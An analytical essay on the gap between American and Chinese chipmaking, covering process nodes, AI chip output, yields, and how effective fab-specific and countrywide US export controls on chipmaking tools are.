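The lead has grown by most measures. American AI chips have pulled further ahead of Chinese ones, and the leading fabs have moved to new nodes while SMIC has spent four years improving its 7nm process. But China makes many more advanced chips than it did in 2022, and the controls on chipmaking equipment are only part of why the gap has widened.

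### Four ways to measure the lead

A lead in chipmaking can mean the number of generations between the best chips each side can make, or the gap between the two sides in mass production. It can also mean the difference in how many advanced chips each side makes, or in the total computing power of their AI chips.

These measures can move in opposite directions. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), McGuire considered a scenario deliberately generous to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. In that scenario, Huawei's output rises from 800,000 AI chips in 2025 to 4 million in 2027, yet its total computing power falls from about 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia also makes more chips and its chips improve faster.

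China's computing power also depends on the chips it imports. The United States approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a November 2026 Reuters headline listed by the Council on Foreign Relations. Any that arrive reduce the American lead in computing power without improving Chinese fabs.

### Counting generations

In testimony to Congress in November 2025, McGuire said that China's most advanced logic production was two generations behind the leaders in 2019 and three behind by 2025. He put the gap at five generations at the node where China has enough capacity.

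His source for 2019 is a news report that SMIC had started making 14nm chips, when TSMC was already producing at 7nm. He does not list the nodes he counts, but all three figures fit the sequence 14, 10, 7, 5, 3 and 2nm. The node where China has enough capacity would then be 14nm. Applying the same sequence to other dates gives an uneven picture:

| Date | SMIC's best node | TSMC's best node | Gap in generations |
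|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | 14nm, just starting | 7nm | 2 |
| December 2020 | 14nm | 5nm | 3 |
| Mid-2022 | 7nm, in small numbers | 5nm | 1 |
| End of 2025 | 7nm | 2nm, just starting | 3 |

By 2025 the gap had grown by one generation since 2019, as McGuire says, and by two since mid-2022, just before the October rules, but it was no larger than in December 2020. The 2022 figure also counts chips that SMIC could barely produce. In mass production SMIC was still at 14nm that year, three generations behind, so by that stricter test the gap has not grown. McGuire gives no earlier figure to compare with the five-generation gap, so it cannot show a trend.

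Node names also hide progress within a generation. In late 2025, SMIC's third version of 7nm, N+3, appeared in a Huawei phone chip. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took the chip apart and measured about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million they found for TSMC's N6. TSMC had N6 in production by the end of 2020, so by this measure SMIC is about five years behind. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* found that N+3 was still much less dense than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

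Epoch AI, a research organisation that published a detailed comparison of Huawei and Nvidia in 2026, expects TSMC's leading process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030. If so, TSMC's lead in density will hold steady even as it moves to new nodes.

Density alone does not determine performance. Ahmad and Wagner report that one of Apple's low-power processor cores does 20% more work than the main core in Huawei's chip while drawing 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's core. Some of that difference comes from Apple's newer node and some from its better design.

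### Comparing AI chips

McGuire estimated that the best American AI chip had five times the processing power of China's best. Based on the product roadmaps that Nvidia and Huawei had published that year, he expected China's best chip to fall from 20% of the American chip's processing power to 4% by the end of 2027. A month later, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, he put the 2027 gap at 17 times, which would leave the Chinese chip with about 6% of the American chip's processing power.

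Both projections assume the two companies deliver what they promised. Epoch AI also calculates a roughly 17-fold gap for 2027, but notes reports that Nvidia's most powerful systems for that year have been delayed to 2028. It expects Nvidia's best chip in 2028 to have 9 to 18 times the power of a Huawei chip from the same year.

A chip's usefulness depends on much more than its processing power. Running a large AI model often depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei may offer as much of this memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia. Nvidia has the advantage in software. McGuire cites researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performed only 60% as well as Nvidia's older H100, although the two chips' specifications are closer than that.

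A bigger problem is that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC made more than 2.9 million dies for the 910C. (A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and an AI chip may contain several.) Huawei used a front company to get them made, in breach of US export controls. McGuire's 20% therefore partly compares two chips made in Taiwan, and is a poor measure of Chinese fabs.

Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, is better evidence because it relies much more on SMIC. The 950 has less processing power than the 910C. McGuire suspects SMIC is struggling to make powerful chips in quantity. Epoch AI points out that Huawei shrank each of the chip's two computing dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably because SMIC's process leaves too many defects on large dies.

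### How many chips could China's machines print?

SMIC could partly make up for weaker chips by producing more of them. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, concludes that China's DUV machines will "almost certainly" be able to print 1.6 million high-end logic dies in 2026, which is Huawei's target.

ASML shipped 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024, and Chinese buyers took about 70% of them, or roughly 90. Each can make at least 275 wafer exposures an hour, or 2.4 million a year if it runs nonstop. A 7nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and a fab without EUV has to expose the dozen or so most critical layers two to four times each. The report estimates that these 90 machines alone could support several million wafers a year.

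That figure looks high. Ninety machines running nonstop would make about 217 million exposures a year, enough for about 2.2 million wafers at 100 exposures per wafer. Maintenance would reduce that number, but fabs could raise it by using older dry machines for the coarser layers.

The report does not give a die size or settle on a yield, meaning the share of dies that work, though it cites a yield as low as 20% for SMIC's 5nm process. Larger dies yield worse because each is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, a process that yields 70% on a phone chip of 137 square millimetres would yield only 12% on a die of 800. Applying the same defect rate to Huawei's two die sizes gives these rough figures:

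| Die | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer | Wafers needed for 1.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 665 mm² (Ascend 910C) | 80 | 18% | 14 | 110,000 |
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 140 | 35% | 50 | 32,000 |

Even the larger die would need only about a twentieth of the 90 machines' theoretical capacity, so the conclusion holds under pessimistic assumptions about yield. But it doesn't predict China's actual output, because fabs also use these machines for phone chips and older products, and they need enough etching, deposition and measuring tools to match the lithography capacity.

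Published yield estimates are in a similar range. A consultant quoted in Lapedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* (2025) estimated yields of 25 to 46% for Huawei chips on a 7nm-class process and 15 to 36% on a 5nm-class one, depending on the chip. An investment analyst in the same article believed SMIC's 5nm-class pilot line was yielding less than 20%. These estimates come from outside SMIC. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) suggests that Chinese companies could get reasonable yields by making smaller dies and joining them in one package, as Huawei has started to do.

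### How many does China make?

SMIC's capacity for advanced chips is growing. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* forecast that it would reach nearly 50,000 wafers a month in 2025, as SMIC expanded in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing. TSMC is still far ahead. Its capacity at 2nm alone is on course to reach 100,000 wafers a month, according to TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026).

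Estimates of China's output of finished AI chips vary widely. For 2025, the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000, while SemiAnalysis projected that Huawei alone would ship 805,000, up from 507,000 in 2024, as The Decoder reported. The dies from TSMC help explain the higher number, since Huawei could use them to finish and ship chips without a Chinese fab making the dies.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. In computing power, Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia. At the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei, the share would be 6%.

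Other estimates put the share lower. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 1 to 2% as much as the United States, and Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* puts it at less than 1%, counting only Huawei's newest chips. Epoch AI's figure is higher partly because it includes older Huawei models built with stockpiled foreign memory. Some of these estimates come from supporters of strict controls, but all put Huawei's output at a small fraction of its American competitors'.

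Analysts disagree about what limits China's output of AI chips. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, point to SMIC's manufacturing capacity. TrendForce also reported that SMIC was short of advanced capacity, and said that N+2, the version before N+3, was still China's most advanced process with good stability and yield. Epoch AI thinks the tighter limit is high-bandwidth memory, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck for Huawei's AI chips. Both views could be right, because Huawei's rivals may lack wafers while Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory. Half of the chips Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026 use slower memory instead.

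Chinese memory makers are closer to the frontier than SMIC, at least in ordinary DRAM. Ahmad and Wagner took phones apart and found memory from CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, in some and Samsung memory in others. The CXMT memory was about one generation behind the Samsung memory, which Samsung has sold in volume since 2022. In high-bandwidth memory, Epoch AI puts Chinese products two generations behind.

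The lead in the quantity of high-bandwidth memory is likely to shrink. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable supply as Chinese makers can provide to Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would rise from about 3 times to 9. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia's advantage in total computing power would still fall by half, from about 200 times to 100.

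### How much did the equipment controls cause?

Much of the gap at the frontier probably comes from the 2019 ban on EUV exports, which predates the goal of the largest possible lead. TSMC used EUV for its 5nm process in 2020. Without those machines, SMIC would have struggled to get past 7nm even if Washington had imposed no new controls in October 2022. McGuire thinks 5nm production may also require advanced American etching and deposition tools, which the later rules restricted. SMIC lacks both EUV machines and these tools, so it is impossible to tell from its record how much each matters.

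Ahmad and Wagner treat their comparison of SMIC's N+3 and TSMC's N6 as a test of export controls, since the processes have similar density and only TSMC could buy any equipment it wanted. To print its finest wiring, SMIC had to turn each printed line into four, while TSMC only had to turn each into two. The extra steps raise costs and create more chances for layers to be misaligned. This is good evidence that the controls made production harder. But TSMC also has more experience and customers, and the comparison does not separate the effect of losing EUV from the effect of losing American tools.

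Evidence on the effect of the 2022 rules is mixed. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC developed its N+3 process with equipment it had bought before 2022 and some Chinese tools. This suggests that the rules kept newer machines out of SMIC's most advanced work but came too late to stop it from improving. SemiAnalysis attributes SMIC's growing capacity to continued access to foreign tools, some of which companies in allied countries sold to fabs under US restrictions.

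Stockpiling makes the effect of the controls harder to see. The American Enterprise Institute report says that Chinese companies had two years to buy equipment before the Netherlands tightened its rules in September 2024. Chinese firms also collected 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before US limits took effect. Announcing a control can therefore raise the buyer's output at first, and the harm may appear only when the stock runs out. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign memory in 2026, so output in 2027 should be a better guide to the controls' effect.

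The delay is longer for chipmaking machines. In *Lithography War*, a lithography engineer writing as @lithos_graphein (2026) argues that Washington's position will improve over time because the chips China can make with its current machines will become obsolete.

The gap might have grown more without Chinese subsidies and political pressure, which work against the controls. TrendForce reports that central and local governments are pressing chipmakers to expand. According to Ahmad and Wagner, the government directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another large Chinese chipmaker.

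The controls may have strengthened this effort by removing foreign competition. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) describes a captive market for SMIC, which was using 93.7% of its capacity and raising prices. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei earned $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025 and expected about $12 billion in 2026. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that SMIC's sales reached another record of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with 91% coming from China. Such revenue helps pay for research and new fabs.

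The gap in generations has grown since mid-2022 mainly because SMIC did not reach the next node. TSMC was not speeding up, since it began mass production at 5nm in 2020, 3nm in 2022 and 2nm in 2025.

In AI chips, by contrast, Nvidia is likely to pull ahead of Huawei, even though Huawei plans to double its chips' performance in each of the two generations after the 950. Nvidia can combine better nodes with larger packages and faster memory. Huawei also faces restrictions unrelated to SMIC's equipment. It lost legal access to TSMC in 2020, and the December 2024 rules restricted its supply of high-bandwidth memory. Even with every American tool, SMIC would probably have been a poor substitute for TSMC.

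The 2022 rules therefore probably limited the yield and number of SMIC's 7nm chips more than they limited which node it could reach. The available figures do not show how large that effect is.

### A better comparison

Isolating the effect would require knowing how Chinese fabs would have done without EUV but with continued access to American tools. Foreign-owned memory fabs in China are a fairly close comparison. Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants there cannot get EUV machines either, but the United States has let them keep buying American equipment.

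A researcher could measure how quickly those plants improved before and after October 2022, and do the same for Chinese-owned memory makers. If the Chinese companies slowed down and the foreign plants did not, the 2022 rules would be a likelier cause than the EUV ban. Comparing changes over time would control for much of Samsung and SK Hynix's advantage in experience, but not for Chinese subsidies or any help the foreign plants get from their parent companies. NAND is the best product to compare because manufacturers can make it without EUV.

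Researchers could also compare SMIC's advanced fabs with its older ones, which get similar government support but can buy more American equipment. This would underestimate the controls' effect if SMIC moved tools or engineers from the older fabs to the advanced ones. Both comparisons need figures for working chips per wafer and wafers per month at each fab, which chipmakers rarely publish.

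## When is a fab-specific limit enough?

A fab-specific limit can be stricter than a countrywide one in what it covers, because it can include even ordinary cleaning machines that few people would want to withhold from a whole country. It also means fewer lost sales, because other fabs can keep buying. Whether it is enough depends on whether advanced fabs can get the tools some other way.

### The case for restricting particular fabs

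Much of the equipment in an advanced fab is ordinary. A countrywide ban on a few advanced tools leaves the fab free to buy everything else, so it can still repair its production lines and, if it has stockpiled the banned tools, build new ones. Cutting off the fab completely makes both harder. According to McGuire, SMIC South, which has China's largest 7nm line, has lost all access to American technology.

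Restricting particular fabs also costs allies less. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that in 2024 ASML and Tokyo Electron together earned 19% of their worldwide revenue from Chinese companies that the United States had restricted by February 2025. Sales to all of China made up 36% of ASML's revenue and as much as 44% of Tokyo Electron's, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). If the Dutch and Japanese governments had blocked every sale to the restricted companies, ASML and Tokyo Electron would have lost about half as much revenue as they would have by leaving China altogether.

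Fab-specific limits suit a small-yard policy that targets dangerous users. A diplomat asking Japan to stop supplying a fab that makes chips for Huawei can point to what that fab does, which is a more specific argument than one about a type of machine. The limits also give other Chinese companies a reason to stay out of advanced production, since they would lose their American suppliers by entering it.

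These advantages hold only if officials know what each fab makes, tools stay where suppliers delivered them, and foreign companies don't sell what American ones withhold.

### What the toolmakers' sales show

The best evidence comes from the House Select Committee on the CCP, which spent 11 months investigating the industry. All five leading toolmakers gave the committee figures for their fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025, and it assumed they were accurate. It counted a Chinese company as restricted if the company or a known affiliate was on the Entity List, on a Treasury list that bars certain American investment, or on a Pentagon list of companies with military ties. Of these lists, only the Entity List restricts equipment exports, so a sale to a "restricted" company did not necessarily need a license. The committee did not look for legal violations.

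Eight companies were among every toolmaker's top thirty Chinese customers over those three years. Five of them are restricted: SMIC's Beijing company, the memory maker YMTC, and three newer firms called SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn.

The United States put the three newer firms on the Entity List only in December 2024, after nearly all of these sales. Their rank among the customers is therefore evidence that Washington was slow to restrict them, and doesn't show much about how well fab-specific limits work once they are in place. YMTC was not listed until December 2022, so it too could buy freely for part of the period.

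SMIC was on the list throughout, but on permissive terms. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licenses to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates. The Bureau of Industry and Security approved 110, refused 22, and returned or had not yet decided the rest. It approved 39 of another toolmaker's 66 applications and refused five. The committee thinks the approved exports were very likely not advanced equipment. Even so, the Bureau approved most of the applications, so SMIC's case is weak evidence of what a strict list could do.

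### Did foreign suppliers fill the gap?

The committee also added up each toolmaker's sales to companies that were already restricted at the time of sale. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American firms' annual total of such sales fell by 56%, or about $1 billion, to $786 million. (A footnote describes this as the fall in a different measure, apparently by mistake.) Over the same period, ASML's total more than tripled to $2.98 billion and Tokyo Electron's more than tripled to $1.23 billion, a combined increase of at least $2.8 billion.

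The increase has several causes besides foreign companies replacing American ones. The lists grew during the period, so an existing customer such as YMTC could move into the restricted group without buying more. ASML and Tokyo Electron were also selling much more to China overall. Restricted buyers' share of the two companies' Chinese revenue rose by half, which means the companies' total Chinese revenue at least doubled. McGuire told Congress that this total grew by only 50%, which makes the shift toward restricted buyers look larger than it was.

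Most of the increase probably didn't directly replace the American firms' sales either, because ASML's lithography machines have no American rivals. Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion is a better upper limit on the business the American firms could have lost to a foreign competitor.

But a fab needs lithography as well as etching and deposition, so ASML's sales still helped restricted fabs expand. The contrast between American and allied companies is also hard to explain without the controls. The same lists applied to both, so as the lists grew, the American figure should have risen too. The American restrictions therefore reduced American sales, but allied companies were free to make up part of the loss.

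The United States restricts everything for advanced fabs, while allied governments restrict only some tools. American companies also had a way around the rules. McGuire says the Biden administration extended its jurisdiction in 2024 after learning that overseas subsidiaries of American and allied firms were selling certain equipment to listed fabs without a license.

### New fabs and old lists

A list can only include fabs that officials have identified, and China keeps building new ones. Companies can keep buying equipment until they are restricted, and Lam's sales are the clearest example. In fiscal 2023, 29% of Lam's revenue from China came from companies that were already restricted, and another 10% came from companies that the United States would restrict by February 2025. A year later, the first group's share had fallen to 7% and the second group's had risen to 52%.

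The committee suspects that new companies were replacing restricted ones, though it says only that Lam "may have shifted some sales". But new fabs buy a lot of equipment, and some might have bought as much even if Washington had never restricted their predecessors. The 52% may also include the memory maker CXMT, which was on the Pentagon's list but not the Entity List. Whatever the explanation, more than half of Lam's business in China was with companies that Washington would soon consider dangerous.

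Shared ownership makes fab-specific limits harder to keep up to date. Pengxinwei, a chipmaker that the committee links to Huawei, joined the Entity List in December 2022. Its owner, a company belonging to the Shenzhen city government, also owned SwaySure and Pengxinxu, which Washington did not list until December 2024. For those two years, the rules barred American toolmakers from supplying Pengxinwei but let them supply the other two, unless they knew that these companies made advanced chips.

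The suspended affiliates rule would not have solved this problem by itself. It depends on what listed companies own and treats even a significant minority stake as a warning sign, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025). Pengxinwei shared an owner with its sister companies but did not own them, so the rule would have reached them only if that owner had been listed.

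In November 2025, McGuire gave Congress a table of companies that he thought should join the list:

| Parent or group | Unlisted companies or sites | McGuire's concern |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Jing Peng Hi-Tech, Dongguan Guangmao, Wuhan CXT and others | They develop chips for Huawei, often across the street from listed fabs |
| SMIC | New fabs in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin | SMIC describes them as 28nm fabs, but they may be working on more advanced chips |
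| YMTC | Subsidiaries and front companies | They help the parent to buy restricted equipment |
| Huali, part of the Hua Hong group | The parent company and fabs in Shanghai, Chengdu and elsewhere | Huali is developing a 7nm process |

McGuire also pointed out that several listed subsidiaries, including SMIC's in Tianjin and YMTC's XMC, had softer license terms than their parent companies and could still receive equipment.

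The table gives no evidence for the individual sites, so it is better read as one informed person's suspicions. If he is right, the law already covers some of these fabs, because a seller needs a license for any fab it knows makes advanced chips. Listing them would still help, since sellers would no longer have to find out for themselves what those fabs make.

McGuire turned out to be right about Huali. In April 2026, the Commerce Department ordered several American toolmakers to stop shipping certain tools and materials to two Hua Hong sites. Freifeld of Reuters wrote that Applied Materials, Lam and KLA were believed to be among the companies that received the department's letters. One site, Fab 6 in Shanghai, makes 28 and 22nm chips, according to Huali's website. Her sources said that Huali had started work on 7nm chips there in 2025, with help from the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier,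 and planned to make a few thousand 7nm wafers a month by the end of 2026. The other site, 8a, did not appear on the website and was apparently still under construction.

Letters can impose a fab-specific limit quickly because they require a license without the long process of writing a rule. These letters arrived before Huali was due to reach even its modest production target. If 8a was still largely empty, losing American suppliers then could do a lot of damage. One of Freifeld's sources said American suppliers could lose billions of dollars, which suggests how much equipment the sites might have bought.

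The letters are also an example of delay. Work on 7nm began in 2025, McGuire warned Congress about it that November, and the letters went out five months later. Until then, Fab 6 was free to buy American tools, and it keeps the ones it has. An American seller that checked the fab's public description would have found nothing more advanced than 22nm. Officials seem to have needed time both to find out about the work and to act on it.

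The restrictions may also have gaps. Such a letter applies only to the companies that receive one, and it was unclear whether other suppliers had, according to *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls. McGuire called the letters overdue and said they would have no effect unless they also covered the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. That is probably too strong, since moving an order abroad takes time and some American tools have no good substitute. But Hua Hong could replace at least some of the tools with foreign or Chinese ones.

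### Listing the fabs that may buy

The United States has also used fab-specific rules to loosen controls, by letting particular fabs receive goods without the license they would otherwise need. A fab that wants this permission has to show that it is safe, so officials don't have to find every dangerous fab themselves.

The Bureau of Industry and Security created the validated end-user programme for this purpose in June 2007. A company that passed a review by several government departments and accepted inspections could receive approved goods at named sites without a separate license for each shipment. The first five Chinese companies to qualify had accounted for about 18% of licensed American exports to China in 2006, according to FreightWaves' *Commerce approves first 5 Chinese firms for VEU status*, so approving a few buyers could remove a lot of paperwork.

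SMIC and Hua Hong NEC were two of the five. SMIC's permission covered chipmaking equipment at five sites and had no expiry date, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendment to Existing Validated End-User Authorization in the People's Republic of China*. Thirteen years later SMIC was on the Entity List, and in 2026 the Commerce Department was stopping shipments to another part of the Hua Hong group.

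The original reviewers may have judged both companies correctly by the standard they used, which was a record of purely civilian work. By 2020, Washington was worried about how advanced the chips were as well as who used them. Permission for a site guards only against the dangers the government had in mind when it granted it, and without an expiry date it can stay in force after the government's concerns change.

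In 2023 the Biden administration used the programme to spare allied companies, letting Samsung and SK Hynix bring most American equipment into their fabs in China indefinitely. The Trump administration ended this arrangement on December 31, 2025, and TSMC's site in Nanjing lost its permission on the same day, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*. In *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security called the permissions a loophole and complained that no American-owned fab had them. The Bureau said it would license what these companies needed to run their existing fabs, but not to expand or upgrade them.

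The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) estimated that ending the permissions for just three companies would add about 1,000 license applications a year. The bureau had expected only 75 from the entire December 2024 package. The three companies now operate under annual licenses with limits on quantity.

The new arrangement lets officials treat maintenance and expansion differently at the same fab, but the two are hard to separate. *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026) reports that SK Hynix wants to install American equipment in its existing, empty cleanroom in Dalian. The company argues that this should qualify because it is not building a new facility, but Washington seems to regard it as an expansion. The limit on upgrades may also already be weak.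 *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that both companies are spending more to upgrade existing lines in China through 2027, though possibly with equipment from other countries.

Washington can also offer permission in exchange for investment in the United States. SK Hynix says profits from Dalian would help pay for two memory fabs in New York, on which its subsidiary Solidigm plans to spend about $45 billion. By early November 2026, the Commerce Department had neither approved nor formally refused the Dalian equipment, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), and the two sides were still negotiating a separate license for upkeep in 2027. If the department approves the equipment, it will have allowed more advanced production in China in return for more in the United States.

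Fab-specific limits are partly meant to hold back Chinese toolmakers, but they could also help those companies by leaving chipmakers unsure of their access to Western tools. Samsung and SK Hynix have been testing Chinese tools, which are 20 to 30% cheaper than Western ones, in case the United States tightens its rules, according to an August 2026 report by the Thai news outlet bangkokbiznews. If they start to buy these tools, Chinese toolmakers will gain two of the most demanding customers in the industry.

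### When ordinary sales feed advanced fabs

Tools sold to older fabs can end up in advanced production in two ways. Someone can move the machines, which is hard to trace inside China, or the fab that bought them can start making more advanced chips. Fab 6 did the latter, and tracking its machines would not have revealed the change because they never left the building.

Immersion lithography carries both risks. The Dutch government stopped sales of ASML's better immersion machines to China, but Chinese companies could still buy a less advanced model, the NXT:1980i, for fabs that officially made older chips. Chinese orders for this model nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. It is useful for 28nm chips and can also make 7nm ones. The House Select Committee on the CCP thinks buyers could be diverting these machines to advanced fabs, but gives no figure. Stockpiling for older fabs would also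 explain some of the orders.

To make diversion harder, the committee suggested that toolmakers sell only to the final user, tell the Bureau about each shipment, inspect fabs routinely and fit suitable machines with location trackers. Inspections look the most useful because an inspector could notice a change in what a fab makes as well as a missing machine. They work best for tools that already need regular visits from the supplier, such as lithography machines.

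An example with invented numbers shows how much diversion matters. Suppose fabs in China want 100 tools of a certain kind each year, all from American companies, with 30 for listed advanced fabs and 70 for other fabs. The United States refuses to license the 30. If a fifth of the other 70 end up in advanced production, it gets 14 tools instead of 30, a cut of 53%.

| Share of the other 70 that ends up in advanced production | Tools that get through | Cut in supply to advanced production |
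|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| One tenth | 7 | 77% |
| One fifth | 14 | 53% |
| Three tenths | 21 | 30% |

The table assumes that no tools were being diverted before the control and that foreign companies do not supply replacements. If they replaced ten of the 30 refused tools while a fifth of the permitted tools were still diverted, 24 would get through and the cut would be only 20%.

The result also depends on the listed fabs' share of the market. If they needed only ten tools and other fabs needed 90, diverting a fifth of the 90 would provide 18, more than enough to replace everything the listed fabs had lost. A fab-specific limit is therefore easiest to defeat when advanced fabs make up a small part of the market, which is also when it preserves the most trade.

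China's actual market is less lopsided. From 2022 to 2024, four of the five toolmakers earned 45% of their Chinese revenue from companies that the United States had restricted by February 2025. If listed fabs wanted 45 of the 100 tools and one fifth of the other 55 leaked to them, they would get 11, a cut of 76%. That is a fairly good result, but revenue is only a rough guide to the number of tools. The calculation also assumes that the list is up to date, which it was not for much of that period.

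A government that wants a relative lead could accept a 53% cut for ordinary tools. Fourteen extra etching machines would let China make more of the chips it can already make, but would not necessarily help it reach the next node. The same leak would be much more serious for a machine that the next node requires, because a fab might need only a few to develop the process.

Fourteen tools a year matter more to a government that wants the largest possible lead. After three years, advanced fabs would have 42 of them, less than half of the 90 they would otherwise have bought, but those 42 would keep making chips. Such a government could accept the 53% reduction only if blocking the remaining 14 tools a year would shrink its lead more than the tools would, for instance by cutting its own toolmakers' research budgets or driving allies away.

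## What would countrywide limits add, and what would they cost?

In the example of 100 tools, the United States refused to license 30 for advanced fabs, but 14 of the 70 that other fabs bought ended up in advanced production. A countrywide ban would stop those 14. It would also stop the remaining 56, which would have made ordinary chips. The number of ordinary sales lost for each diverted tool depends on how common diversion is:

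| Share of the other 70 that ends up in advanced production | Diverted tools a ban would stop | Ordinary tools it would also stop | Ordinary tools lost per diverted tool stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 7 | 63 | 9 |
| One fifth | 14 | 56 | 4 |
| Three tenths | 21 | 49 | 2.3 |

McGuire and the House Select Committee on the CCP think countrywide limits are worth the loss of ordinary sales. McGuire told Congress that, given the stakes, "our risk tolerance for failure should be very low". Both want to add the countrywide limits while keeping the existing cutoff of advanced fabs.

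### Why countrywide limits are harder to evade

Under a countrywide limit, nobody has to find out what a fab makes. The American Enterprise Institute, which recommends such limits for lithography machines, argues that officials would also no longer have to prove that a seller knew its customer would misuse the equipment.

American officials can learn little about a machine once it is in China. Eight members of Congress from both parties wrote to the secretaries of state and commerce in February 2026 that inspectors need permission from the Chinese authorities, that a visit can take weeks or months to arrange, and that Chinese security personnel escort the inspectors (*House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Chairman Mast Lead Letter*, 2026). A fab with that much warning has time to hide a problem. Toolmakers' engineers visit more often, but a toolmaker may lose a customer if its engineers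 report a problem.

A countrywide limit also deals with fabs that change what they make. Huali's Fab 6 could buy American tools as a maker of older chips and then start work on 7nm. Under a countrywide limit, it could not have bought the restricted tools. Such a limit also deals with tools that buyers upgrade after delivery. The lawmakers cited a *Financial Times* report that Chinese companies were upgrading imported tools, probably beyond the level that export controls allow.

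Buyers could still try to smuggle machines in from other countries, whole or in pieces. The American Enterprise Institute takes the risk of smuggling in pieces seriously but thinks assembling a lithography machine from separately bought parts is much harder than buying a complete one. It proposes restricting whole machines first and vital parts later.

Countrywide limits on ordinary equipment could also slow growth in the number of advanced chips China makes, because a fab could no longer expand by getting extra tools through an unlisted fab. China would still have the machines it already owns, so a ban on sales would mostly slow expansion. The House Select Committee on the CCP goes too far when it predicts that without foreign equipment, China's advanced production "would grind to a halt".

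Allies may also find it easier to copy a limit on a type of tool than a list of fabs. McGuire says allied countrywide controls already match American ones, whereas allied restrictions on advanced fabs are much weaker. One reason may be legal. Lofgren and Padilla (2024), two Democratic members of Congress from California, pointed out in a letter that no other country had a list like the Entity List. A government with no such list can still restrict a type of machine, because that doesn't require judging each Chinese company that wants to buy it.

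### Which tools would the proposals cover?

The proposals differ greatly in how much ordinary production they would affect. The table leaves out anything that Chinese toolmakers could supply instead.

| Tools kept from all of China | Advanced production affected | Ordinary production also affected |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV machines | New lithography capacity for 7nm logic and other advanced chips | New lines for 28nm and similar chips |
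| All tools in 3B993 and 3B994 | The same, plus new capacity for etching, deposition, cleaning and measurement | Older fabs that use the same tools |
| All tools that handle 300mm wafers | Every new or expanded advanced line | Most new lines at 90nm and below |

The immersion proposal is the narrowest because it covers only one kind of machine. The Netherlands already withholds the more advanced models, and a complete ban would add the less advanced ones, such as the NXT:1980i. The ban would not stop an unlisted fab from buying etching or deposition tools.

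The American Enterprise Institute's version would cover even less. It would limit machines by measurable features, such as how accurately they align one layer with the next, and regulators would normally refuse to license any machine that exceeded the limits. China could still buy lithography machines that could not make advanced chips even after an upgrade.

Technical limits of this kind can leave gaps. In April 2026, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, objected to ASML's plan to ship certain lithography systems to China by the end of the year, according to the committee's press release *Moolenaar Urges US Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026). The machine was the NXT:1965i, an older immersion model that ASML was bringing back. Entry 3B993 covers immersion machines only up to a certain alignment error, and Moolenaar wanted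 the Commerce Department to remove that limit so that the entry would include this model. Applying 3B993 to the whole country without rewording it would leave the same gap.

McGuire and the House Select Committee would apply all of 3B993 and 3B994 countrywide. The Bureau of Industry and Security has already written these entries, so the change would be simple. But it would reverse the Bureau's December 2024 decision to restrict these tools only for certain fabs.

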